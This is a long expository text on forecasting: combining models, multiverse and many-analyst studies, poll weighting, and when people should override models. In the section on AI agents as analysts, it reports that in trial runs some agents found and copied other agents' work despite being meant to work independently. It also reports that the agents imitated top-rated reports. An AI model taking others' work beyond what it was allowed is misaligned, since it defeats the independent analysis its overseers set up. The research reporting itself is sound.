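People who answered the two questions did about as well as the algorithm, slightly worse on one measure and better on the other. They did better than people who picked a forecast directly. Both groups chose the worst of the four models less often than AIC did. One reason may be that AIC's penalty led it to select a trend too rarely. It selected a model with a trend for 7 of the 32 series (22%), but such a model turned out to be best for 14 (44%). People who answered the questions chose a trend 54% of the time, which was too often but closer to the right share.

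Averaging the forecasts from the algorithm's chosen model and the participant's beat the algorithm alone for 90% of participants on scaled error and 99% on percentage error. The average differed from the algorithm's forecast only when the two chose different models, in which case it hedged between them. Groups of five people almost always beat the algorithm when the researchers weighted each model by its number of votes. Using only the most popular model was less accurate because it ignored the minority's votes.

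Scaled error depended very little on who made the choice. Differences between participants accounted for about 0.3% of its variance, and differences between series for about 82%. The remaining 18% came from how particular choices performed on particular series. Practitioners were not reliably better than students.

Forecasting skill could still be valuable despite the 0.3%, because the experiment limited its use. Everyone had to choose from the same four models, which limited how good or bad anyone could be, and nobody knew what the series were about. A sales manager who knew that a competitor was closing could not have used that knowledge. Within those limits, how the researchers put the question made more difference than who answered it. Asking about trend and season lowered the scaled error by 0.05, while the standard deviation between participants was 0.03.

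### What averaging protects against

A model's forecast can go wrong because of random variation in the past data, poorly estimated parameters, or the wrong model form. Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, separated these three sources of error on 4,004 series from the M and M3 competitions.

They first made 99 alternative histories of each series. A program split the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and an irregular remainder. It then cut the remainder into short blocks, drew blocks at random to build a new remainder, and added the trend and seasonal pattern back. Each alternative history resembles one that could have happened with different random variation. For one monthly series, the software chose the same form of model as it had for the real history in only 27 of the 99 alternatives.

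The researchers could then vary one thing at a time:

- To vary only the data, they kept the form and settings chosen for the real series, applied them to every alternative history and averaged the forecasts.
- To vary only the settings, they kept the form, re-estimated its settings on every alternative history, and applied all of those settings to the real series.
- To vary only the form, they let the software choose a form for every alternative history and fitted each chosen form to the real series. A form that the software chose 28% of the time got 28% of the weight.

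They also tried varying everything at once, and they tried a weighted average whose weights come from the information criterion, so it needs no alternative histories. The table gives the average percentage errors.

| Method | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| One selected model | 13.90 | 14.71 |
| Average weighted by information criterion | 13.60 | not possible |
| Everything varies | 13.70 | 14.04 |
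| Only the form varies | 13.65 | 13.99 |
| Only the settings vary | 13.76 | 14.45 |
| Only the data vary | 13.95 | 14.48 |

The form of the model mattered most in both families. Averaging over forms alone did slightly better than averaging over everything. Averaging over the data alone made exponential smoothing slightly worse. Averaging over settings helped ARIMA by this measure but made it worse by scaled error.

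All of these differences are small. For exponential smoothing, the best average reduced the error by about 2%, from 13.90 to 13.60. For ARIMA the reduction was about 5%, perhaps because the program has more forms to choose from and so can choose badly more often. The choice of form was the most important decision the researchers tested, but almost all of the error remained even when it was handled better.

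### Why averages work

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the error of their average is

(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂) ÷ 4.

If the errors of two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated, the average of the forecasts has a typical error of 7.1, because one forecast is often too high when the other is too low. With a correlation of 0.5 the typical error is 8.7, and with 0.9 it is 9.7. Each additional forecast of the same kind helps less. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number would only bring the error down to 9.5.

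An average can be less accurate than the best forecast in it. If the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 10 and 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 13.2, so anyone who knew which forecast was better would do better to use it alone. But that is hard to know in advance, and the main benefit of averaging is that it reduces the risk of picking the wrong model. *To combine or not to combine* (2005) found that on the M3 series the best individual forecasts were as accurate as the best combinations, but they could be identified only after the outcomes were known.

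#### Why equal weights are hard to beat

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of work on methods that range from simple averages to weights that change over time. Simple averages often do as well as or better than the elaborate schemes, even though they give good and mediocre forecasts the same weight. Forecasters call this the combination puzzle. The M5 organisers list nine averages among the top 50 entries, and eight of them used equal weights.

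Suppose the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 10 and 11 and a correlation of 0.8. The best possible weights are 73% and 27%, which give a typical error of 9.84. Equal weights give 9.96, so knowing the best weights would reduce the error by only about 1%. But the forecaster has to estimate the weights from past errors. With 20 past forecasts, her estimate of the 73% has a standard error of about 33 percentage points. It could easily come out at 40% or above 100%, and on average her typical error would be about 10.1, worse than with equal weights. She would need around 40 past forecasts just to match equal weights, and the relative accuracy of the two forecasts would have to stay the same throughout.

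Dawes found the same trade-off with predictors, where equal weights beat regression when there were too few cases. The trade-off suggests that estimated weights should help when there is enough data to learn them. The runner-up in M4 used an algorithm to set its models' weights, which it could learn from a huge number of series instead of one short history. Unequal weights are also sensible if one forecast is much worse than the rest, though dropping that forecast or using the median achieves much the same without estimating anything.

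From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts for the United States from dozens of research teams and combined them into an ensemble. The teams used very different models, including transmission models, fitted curves and machine learning. The ensemble gave the teams equal weight, at first through a mean and later through a median, which a single extreme forecast cannot change much. Over the first year and a half of the pandemic, individual models varied a great deal in how well they forecast deaths, while the ensemble was more consistently accurate. But averaging did not solve the problem of turning points, because when most teams missed a sudden surge in cases, the ensemble missed it too.

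### When all the models make the same mistake

Ebrahim and colleagues found an extreme example in their artificial series. They averaged forecasts from exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, a kind of ensemble that had done well in the M competitions. On one type of seasonal series with only two years of data, ARIMA never included a seasonal component and exponential smoothing rarely did. The combined forecast had 3.0 times the error of the best method, which was to repeat last year's values. The absolute error of a combined forecast can never exceed the mean absolute error of its members, but it can still be large when they are all wrong in the same way.

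Forecasts can also share errors because the outcome is hard to predict from the available data, as in the Fragile Families Challenge. A forecaster can't tell from the correlation alone whether the errors come from a fixable mistake her models share or from chance.

She can find out more by adding a forecast that works differently, such as last year's figure or an estimate from someone who knows the business. If she had added last year's figure for the seasonal series, she would have seen the mistake at once. If she adds several such forecasts and the same cases are still badly forecast, chance or missing information becomes the more likely explanation, and another model built on the same data is unlikely to help.

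## Measuring how far a forecast depends on its specification

Averaging several models gives a forecaster one number that doesn't show how much their forecasts differed, so it is worth measuring the spread first. If all her reasonable models give nearly the same forecast, it hardly matters which one she picks, but if they differ widely, she needs to know which modelling choice causes the difference.

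The usual method is a multiverse analysis, a name that Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, use for a family of similar techniques. It has five steps:

1. List the choices behind the forecast and the defensible options for each.
2. Discard invalid options, and combinations that make no sense together.
3. Run every remaining combination.
4. Plot the results from lowest to highest, and mark under each one which options produced it. Researchers call this plot a specification curve.
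5. Calculate how much of the spread each choice explains.

Suppose the shop's accountant wants to forecast how much sales will grow over the next five years. He can extend the past trend as a straight line or as a growth curve, and he can keep or drop the months when roadworks closed the street.

| | Keep the roadworks months | Drop them |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 12% |
| Growth curve | 30% | 32% |

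The four forecasts average 21%. Their squared distances from that average are 121, 81, 81 and 121, so their variance is 101. To find out how much of this comes from one choice, he replaces each forecast with the average for its option:

share explained by a choice = variance of the option averages ÷ variance of all the forecasts.

The straight-line forecasts average 11% and the growth-curve forecasts 31%. Each average is 10 points from the overall average of 21%, so the choice of trend contributes a variance of 100. The forecasts with and without the roadworks months average 20% and 22%, each 1 point from the overall average, so that choice contributes a variance of 1. The choice of trend therefore explains 100/101, or 99%, of the total variance, and the choice about the roadworks months explains the other 1%. The accountant can spend his time on the trend rather than the roadworks.

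A share means little without the size of the spread. Forecasts of 20.0%, 20.2%, 22.0% and 22.2% would also give the trend a share of 99%, but the choice would hardly matter. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, therefore describe two further measures. One is the standard deviation of all the results, which is about 10 points in the accountant's table. The other is a choice's influence, the average change in the result from switching only that choice. In the same table, the influence is 20 points for the trend and 2 for the roadworks.

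Shares can also miss choices that matter only in combination. If the straight line gave 10% with the roadworks months and 30% without them, and the growth curve gave the reverse, every option would average 20%. Each choice's own share would then be zero, even though the two together would account for all the variation in the forecasts.

### Which specifications belong in the grid

Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations. Linde and colleagues suggest drawing a random sample if there are too many to run. They also warn that deciding which choices to include can itself affect the result. The spread leaves out the effect of any option that nobody thought of.

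A more serious objection is that a full grid gives a bad specification the same weight as a good one. The spread may then reflect poor analyses more than real uncertainty. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If the accountant adds two slight variants of the growth curve that give the same forecasts, six of his eight results come from growth curves, and the average rises from 21% to 26% although he has learned nothing new about sales.

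In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reran a study that Cassee had co-written on how automated testing affects the way programmers review code. They found nine decisions with defensible alternatives, which gave 3,072 possible analyses, and only six of these reproduced the published results. This count is informative only if the other 3,066 analyses were about as good as the original, so Cassee and Feldt tried to leave out unreasonable options, such as statistical tests whose assumptions the data did not meet.

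It helps to have someone else check the options before any results can influence the decision. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) did this with AI agents in a test of ten published papers. One agent listed the options for each paper, and another judged them before anyone had run an analysis. The second agent rejected 281 of the 1,857 options and called another 624 questionable. With a third of the options questionable, a stricter or more lenient judge could have produced a very different grid.

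The accountant could also weight the specifications by how plausible he finds them. If he gives the growth curve 90% of the weight, the standard deviation falls from 10 points to 6. Better still, he could test both trends on earlier five-year periods, if his records go back far enough. If the straight line did clearly worse, he could drop it, and the remaining forecasts would be two points apart.

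### Many teams with the same data

One team's grid contains only the choices that team thought of. In a many-analyst study, organisers give many teams the same data and question and let each team choose how to analyse the data.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Each team estimated an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for a player with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive relationship and nine found no significant relationship. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Neither the teams' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other teams' ratings of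 their work explained much of the variation in the estimates.

The range overstates the disagreement. The highest estimate had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was barely informative, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39. If a player with very light skin has a 1% chance of a red card in a match, an odds ratio of 1.21 implies a chance of about 1.2% for a player with very dark skin, and 1.39 implies about 1.4%. Teams could disagree about whether the relationship was statistically significant and still make almost the same forecast for the next match.

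In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) found much deeper disagreement. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using surveys from 31 countries. The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Just over half were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for a total of 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

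Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, but these explained only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The team members' characteristics explained at most another 1.2%. Since all the teams had the same core data, and the same specification run on the same data always gives the same result, the rest must come mostly from unrecorded choices or from combinations of choices. Breznau and colleagues tested many pairs of decisions, but with results from only 71 teams, they could include just a few pairs at a time.

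Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses instead of one. They could choose between different measures of immigration and six measures of support, in areas as different as pensions, housing and unemployment. He also pointed out that most of the estimates were close to zero, and that much of the variation was between models from the same team. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

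Both points seem right. The study shows how much researchers disagree when the question is vague, as it often is, but it overstates how much they would disagree about a precise one. Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this vagueness by publishing exact rules for settling each question.

Similar studies exist in other fields. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes one in brain imaging, in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses and no two prepared the data the same way. In finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market works. According to Gao and Xiao, the spread between teams was about as large as the standard error within a typical analysis. Menkveld and colleagues call this spread the "nonstandard error" because it comes from differences between analysts rather than samples.

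### AI agents as analysts

The finance study took 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work. Gao and Xiao repeated the design with 150 AI agents based on two of Anthropic's Claude models. Their version cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. They ran the agents in isolation because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' work.

Every agent received the same trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent had to estimate the yearly trend in six features of the market. The table gives the width of the middle half of the estimates and the single choice that explained the most variance.

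| Feature of the market | Median trend, % a year | Width of the middle half, points | Most influential choice | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.2 | 0.4 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.3 | 10.3 | Type of measure | 62% |
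| Volatility | 3.1 | 0.5 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Efficiency (how hard price changes are to predict) | −0.1 | 2.4 | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Realised spread (what traders earn by offering to buy and sell) | 4.8 | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares times their price, and the price rose. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. Specifying the kind of volume in the question would have removed nearly all the disagreement.

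For the quoted spread, one choice explained 88% of the variance, but the estimates were so close together that it made little practical difference. For volatility, the choice between logarithms and raw values explained only 21% of the variance, yet the range of the middle half of estimates narrowed from 0.5 points to at most 0.12 among agents that made the same choice. A few extreme estimates probably account for much of the remaining variance, because variance squares each estimate's distance from the mean. The plot is therefore useful alongside the percentages.

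Analysts can agree because they share habits. Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 OpenAI agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The middle half of their volume estimates spanned only 1.7 points, so someone using only those agents could have missed how much the definition of volume mattered. All 150 Claude agents fitted the same kind of trend regression, and none used the method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the instructions may have steered the Claude agents towards a regression.

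Other AI agents then reviewed each report, and its author could revise it. As a result, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of the estimates barely moved. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

Finally, Gao and Xiao showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Within the groups of measures where estimates converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. However, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had learned from the reports which measure was better, most of those switching should have moved in the same direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mainly imitating the reports. A team of human or AI forecasters that reads a top-rated answer may likewise agree more closely without becoming more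 accurate.

### Five readings of one Florida poll

Election polls are a better test for forecasting, because the correct answer is eventually known from the vote. Pollsters decide which respondents are likely to vote, and they give more weight to people from groups underrepresented in the sample. In September 2016 the New York Times gave four groups of pollsters the raw answers of 867 likely voters in Florida. The Upshot (2016), the newspaper's data section, published their results alongside its own.

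| Analysts | Who counts as a likely voter | Source for the adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | People "almost certain" to vote | Census data | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | Based on voting history | Voter file | Clinton +1 |
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Everyone except those who said they were unlikely to vote | Voter file | Clinton +4 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Based on voting history | Statistical model of all registered voters | Trump +1 |
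| The Upshot and Siena College | Similar to Ruffini | Similar to Ruffini | Clinton +1 |

Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, explained that his group's result differed mainly because they adjusted for party registration, and the sample contained more registered Democrats than they expected among voters. He also argued that the results were closer than they looked, because a five-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points in the gap between the candidates, or one point in each candidate's share.

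These five results are weak evidence for the Upshot's conclusion that the usual margin of error "doesn't even come close" to covering all the ways a survey can go wrong, though the conclusion may be true. In this poll, sampling error mattered more than the choice of analyst. Siena College's *New York Times Upshot* (2016) gives a margin of 3.3 points for sampling error, which is a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for one candidate's share and about 3.4 for the gap between two candidates. If the analysts' choices add an independent error of two points to the gap, the total is √(3.4² + 2²), or 3.9.

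Trump won Florida by about one point, as Gelman's group had estimated. One success is not enough to show that their method was better, and some voters may have changed their minds in the seven weeks before the election.

### Weighting in the 2024 US election

In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*, the political scientist Josh Clinton (2024) tried several weightings on one national poll from October 2024.

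| Weighting | Harris's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Demographics of the 2020 electorate | 9.0 |
| The same, plus 2020 vote, assuming 15% new voters | 6.7 |
| The same, plus 2020 vote, assuming 5% new voters | 5.2 |
| Demographics, plus party identification from Pew | 3.9 |
| Demographics, plus party identification from Gallup | 0.9 |

Pew and Gallup are polling organisations that estimate how many Americans identify with each party. Giving more weight to people who said they were likely to vote raised the lead from 3.9 to 4.3 with Pew's figures and from 0.9 to 1.3 with Gallup's. The choice between Pew and Gallup explains 98% of the variance in these four results.

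Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points, so every version was too favourable to Harris. The spread between specifications leaves out the mistakes they all share, so it is not a margin of error. As Josh Clinton had warned, weighting cannot correct a sample if, for example, the independents who answer polls are more favourable to Harris than those who don't.

The same choices can matter less across the industry than within one poll. Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (2024) compared national polls from that campaign, allowing for differences such as when and how pollsters had interviewed people. Weighting by education lowered Harris's lead by almost two points. Weighting by past vote or party changed it by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Josh Clinton's sample may have been unusually sensitive to party weighting because 40% of the respondents were Democrats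 and 31% were Republicans.

After the election, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2025) compared 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the campaign with the outcomes. Most choices of method had little relationship to the size of the error. Polls that weighted by party identification or used detailed models of turnout were slightly more accurate, but the firms behind them may have differed in other ways.

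Pollsters still needed to weight their data. In the raw data that some firms shared with AAPOR, the unweighted answers overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average. Demographic weights reduced the error to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4. The choice of specification mattered a great deal, but by 2024 most firms had moved towards similar methods, so the remaining differences had less effect.

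The results also moved closer together in swing states, where the standard deviation of the polls' margins fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024. Some observers suspected that firms were adjusting their numbers to match one another. AAPOR tested this by checking whether each poll was closer to the polls published just before it than to those published just after, and found no overall pattern of this kind. But the polls still overstated the Democratic margin by 2.7 points on average.

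Pollsters agreed much less about groups of voters. Some polls showed Harris ahead by 25 points among Hispanic voters, and others showed her behind. For young adults, white graduates and independents, estimates varied by 15 to 20 points. Small samples explain part of this, but AAPOR also found differences in how firms asked questions, weighted answers and defined the groups.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

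Prediction models that are about equally accurate overall can also differ in their details. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. When modellers tune their models on holdout data, they discard the specifications that do badly, and those that remain often have similar average accuracy. There are 142,506 ways to choose five predictors from 30, and many of the resulting regressions may fit almost equally well.

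Predictive multiplicity occurs when such models give different forecasts for the same person. Suppose two models each predict correctly whether 80 out of 100 borrowers will repay. They agree on everyone if they are wrong about the same 20 people, but disagree on 40 people if they have no errors in common. Accuracy is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how often the models disagree.

For probabilities, there is a simple way to find out from the Brier scores. For any two forecasters,

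average squared difference between their forecasts = 4 × (mean of their two Brier scores − Brier score of their averaged forecast).

If two models both score 0.200 and their average scores 0.190, the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.04, so they typically differ by 20 percentage points. If the average scores 0.199, they typically differ by about 6 points. A small gain from averaging therefore means that the models mostly agree about individuals. This happened in the Fragile Families Challenge, where the teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

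Whether multiplicity matters depends on the decision. A bank forecasting its total losses can use either of two models if both get the total about right. The choice matters more to a borrower whom only one of them would reject. The bank could run several equally accurate models on each application and have someone look more closely at the ones on which the models disagree.

### When specification dominates

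A specification can change a forecast a great deal without changing its accuracy, and most many-analyst studies measure how far the answers differ rather than how accurate they are. These studies also mostly estimate effects, such as the effect of a player's skin tone on red cards, and no later event will reveal the true value. An analyst may therefore never learn that her model is poor, while a forecaster who checks her forecasts against outcomes often will. For this reason, the studies probably overstate how much forecasters would disagree about questions that come up often and have clear answers.

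The claim that specification dominates is most convincing in four situations, which often occur together.

- **There is little data.** Many models will fit it, and no test can reliably separate them. The accountant may have only one or two past five-year periods on which to compare his trends.
- **The horizon is long.** Small differences between models have time to grow, and the outcome comes too late to help the forecaster correct her method.
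- **The forecast extrapolates.** Curves that agree on all the past data can diverge widely beyond it.
- **The outcome is vague.** More data does not help with this. The AI agents had about seven billion rows of market data, and the middle half of their estimates was still between 0.6 and 15 times as wide as a typical agent's standard error. With more data the standard errors would shrink, but the gap between dollars and shares would remain.

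Reasonable models usually differ less when data are plentiful, the horizon is short, the question is precise and forecasts are scored regularly. They may also agree because none can predict much, in which case better specifications will not help.

A forecaster can judge how much the choice of specification matters by comparing the spread between specifications with her typical error on similar past forecasts. If the shop's reasonable models for next month differ by £200 and their typical error is £1,800, choosing between them can improve accuracy only slightly. The five-year forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, so if the accountant's past five-year forecasts were typically wrong by 12 points, the choice of trend could account for much of the error, and he should publish both trends.

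## Overriding a model by hand

Even a well-specified model uses only the predictors it was given, and a forecaster may learn something else before the outcome is known. Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book. An equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has broken his leg. A sensible forecaster would lower the 90%. The equation has no term for broken legs and could hardly have one, because such cases are too rare for anyone to estimate its weight.

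Meehl accepted overrides of this kind but thought that cases as clear as the broken leg were rare. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and it takes no theory of personality to see why a broken leg keeps almost everybody at home. A therapist who overrides a formula because she senses that a patient is ready to change has much weaker evidence. Another therapist might not sense it, and probably nobody has counted how often such patients do change.

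### Why people see too many broken legs

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts. Ten of them involve a real broken leg, and the formula gets all ten wrong. It is right in 80% of the other 990, so its overall accuracy is 79.2%. An expert reviews the forecasts and corrects all ten, but she also overrides the formula in 10% of the ordinary cases because she mistakenly thinks she sees a broken leg. Of those 99 overrides, about 79 turn a correct forecast into a wrong one and 20 do the reverse, so accuracy falls to about 74%. Her overrides would raise accuracy only if she made this mistake in fewer than about 1.7% of the ordinary cases.

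*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study by Leli and Filskov that shows how overriding a formula can reduce accuracy. A formula based on intelligence tests correctly identified 83% of new cases of progressive brain dysfunction. Experienced clinicians identified 58% correctly from the same data, and 75% when they could also see the formula's result. Inexperienced clinicians went from 63% to 68%. Seeing the result helped both groups, but they would have done better by following it every time.

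One reason for false alarms is that every case has unusual details that are easy to build a story around. The forecaster may also count a fact twice. If the new bus stop opened two months ago, last month's sales already reflect some of its effect, so a model that uses those sales needs a smaller correction than she thinks. People are also quick to give up on a formula after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. Few offices keep the original forecast after someone changes it, so that person usually can't find out whether the change helped.

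### Adjusting demand forecasts

Planners at companies that make or sell goods routinely change many of the demand forecasts that a program produces for each product, "ostensibly to take into account exceptional circumstances", as Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) put it in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from three manufacturers and a retailer. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at the manufacturers but not at the retailer.

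Larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more on average, while small ones often made them worse. A planner who expects to lose a big customer has a reason to make a large change. It is harder to think of a fact that would justify moving a forecast by 2%, so many small changes were probably reactions to chance movements in recent sales, or a way for planners to feel in control. Each small change does little harm but takes up a planner's time.

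Upward adjustments were also much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism. Bad news may also be more certain, since a cancelled order has already happened, while the extra sales from a promotion are only expected until the promotion is over.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pools about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more harmful than downward ones, and large downward changes again did well. There was little sign that planners made good use of information the program lacked, and they seemed to respond to cues that had little or no bearing on demand. This is discouraging for the broken-leg defence of adjustments, since private information is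 the main reason to let planners make them.

Better software does not seem to have changed the pattern. In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied planners at a large retailer who could adjust an AI system's forecasts. Large upward adjustments were common and often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally better.

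All of these studies look at forecasts that planners chose to change, and compare them with the program's own. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) instead ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, randomly varying whether its merchants could override a program's stocking decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6%, but raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, for which the program had little history. This justification for overriding differs from the broken leg, because it requires only that the merchants' general sense of a product be more accurate than a model fitted to very little data, not that they know a rare fact about it.

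### Forecasters and weather models

Demand planners often get slow or unclear feedback, because a promotion, a price change and a competitor's shortage can all affect sales in the same month. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so their overrides should be among the best.

Novak and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared US government forecasters with the models they worked from. When predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day, the forecasters had scored 20% to 40% better than the two main American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than the European one. They improved temperature forecasts most when they made large changes to the guidance, of 8°F or more, much as in the demand studies. But they did not beat the best statistical product available at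 about the same time, an average of many model runs corrected for its usual biases. Much of the forecasters' improvement apparently came from corrections that a formula could also make.

Hurricanes are a harder test because they are rarer and the stakes are higher. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. Its forecasters use a range of models and consensus forecasts, which combine several models by a written rule. One consensus, HCCA, weights models by past performance and corrects their biases. In 2025 forecasters also had AI models for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average errors in position for that season, in nautical miles.

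| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: HCCA | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31 | 31 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| 48 | 49 | 53 | 41 | 41 | 43 | 39 |
| 72 | 81 | 87 | 67 | 53 | 57 | 45 |
| 96 | 114 | 118 | 112 | 78 | 82 | 57 |
| 120 | 169 | 162 | 173 | 112 | 121 | 87 |

For scale, a baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion missed by 294 miles in the Atlantic at 72 hours.

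The forecasters beat the consensus at most horizons, though usually by less than 10%, and over the three Atlantic seasons from 2023 to 2025 the two were about equally accurate. DeepMind's model did better than both. Its errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the NHC's at one to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and more than 20% smaller at four and five days in the eastern Pacific. The forecasters could see the version of the model used in this comparison before they issued their own forecast, so at those horizons they would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

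They could not have known that at the time. It was the model's first season, it missed the first storms of the year, and its five-day forecasts in the Atlantic were slightly worse than the NHC's. The season was also short. The 72-hour Atlantic figures come from 103 forecasts of at most eleven storms, and errors for the same storm tend to be correlated. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, rated DeepMind's track forecasts as equal to the official ones or slightly better.

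On wind speed, however, the NHC and DeepMind were about level in the Atlantic, and the NHC was better at every horizon in the eastern Pacific, where its average error at three days was 10.5 knots against DeepMind's 12.9. Storms whose winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day are the hardest for models to forecast. From 2023 to 2025, NHC forecasters caught more of these episodes than the models Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with. The forecasters also used judgement alone to estimate the probability that an area of disturbed weather would become a tropical cyclone. Their probabilities were generally well calibrated at two days but tended to be too low at seven.

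DeepMind's lead on position continued in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures compiled by a former NHC branch chief for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's position errors were smaller than the NHC's, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were again about level on wind speed, where the HCCA consensus did best. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on position in both oceans by mid-October.

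Little of this evidence comes from the Atlantic, which had ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Conventional models at first predicted that Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where it made landfall. But the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the center's own forecast was better on the storm's strength.

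The NHC wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. A model's predicted landfall can move back and forth by a long way every six hours, which would make an evacuation impossible to run. Forecasters therefore change the official track gradually, and Lowry writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest errors but at first jumped around much more than the official forecast did. Steadier forecasts need not always be much less accurate. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts for four and five days ahead were about as accurate as a plain consensus of models and changed less from one forecast to the next. It is unclear how much accuracy the NHC gives up for steadiness compared with DeepMind's model, because their forecasts also differ for other reasons.

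### Mixing instead of overriding

An override lets a person decide, case by case, how far to move from the model. The alternative is to fix the weights on the person's and the model's forecasts in advance. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) proposed the simplest version in the title of their paper, *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager*. They compared managers' forecasts with those of statistical models in five business situations, which involved sales of fashion items from catalogues and the number of coupons customers would redeem. A combination of the two beat both the manager and the model every time. On holdout data, it raised R² by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two alone. Equal weights did nearly as well as fitted ones.

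The mix probably works because the manager's errors differ from the model's, which is also why averaging two models works. She notices when a dress is suddenly in fashion, which the database does not show, but she tends to be optimistic.

Averaging the model's forecast with the person's halves every override. Suppose that when the shopkeeper raises the model's forecast by £2,000, sales are on average £800 higher than the model forecast. She is right to raise it but raises it too much. On average, the model's forecast is £800 too low, hers is £1,200 too high, and the midpoint is £200 too high.

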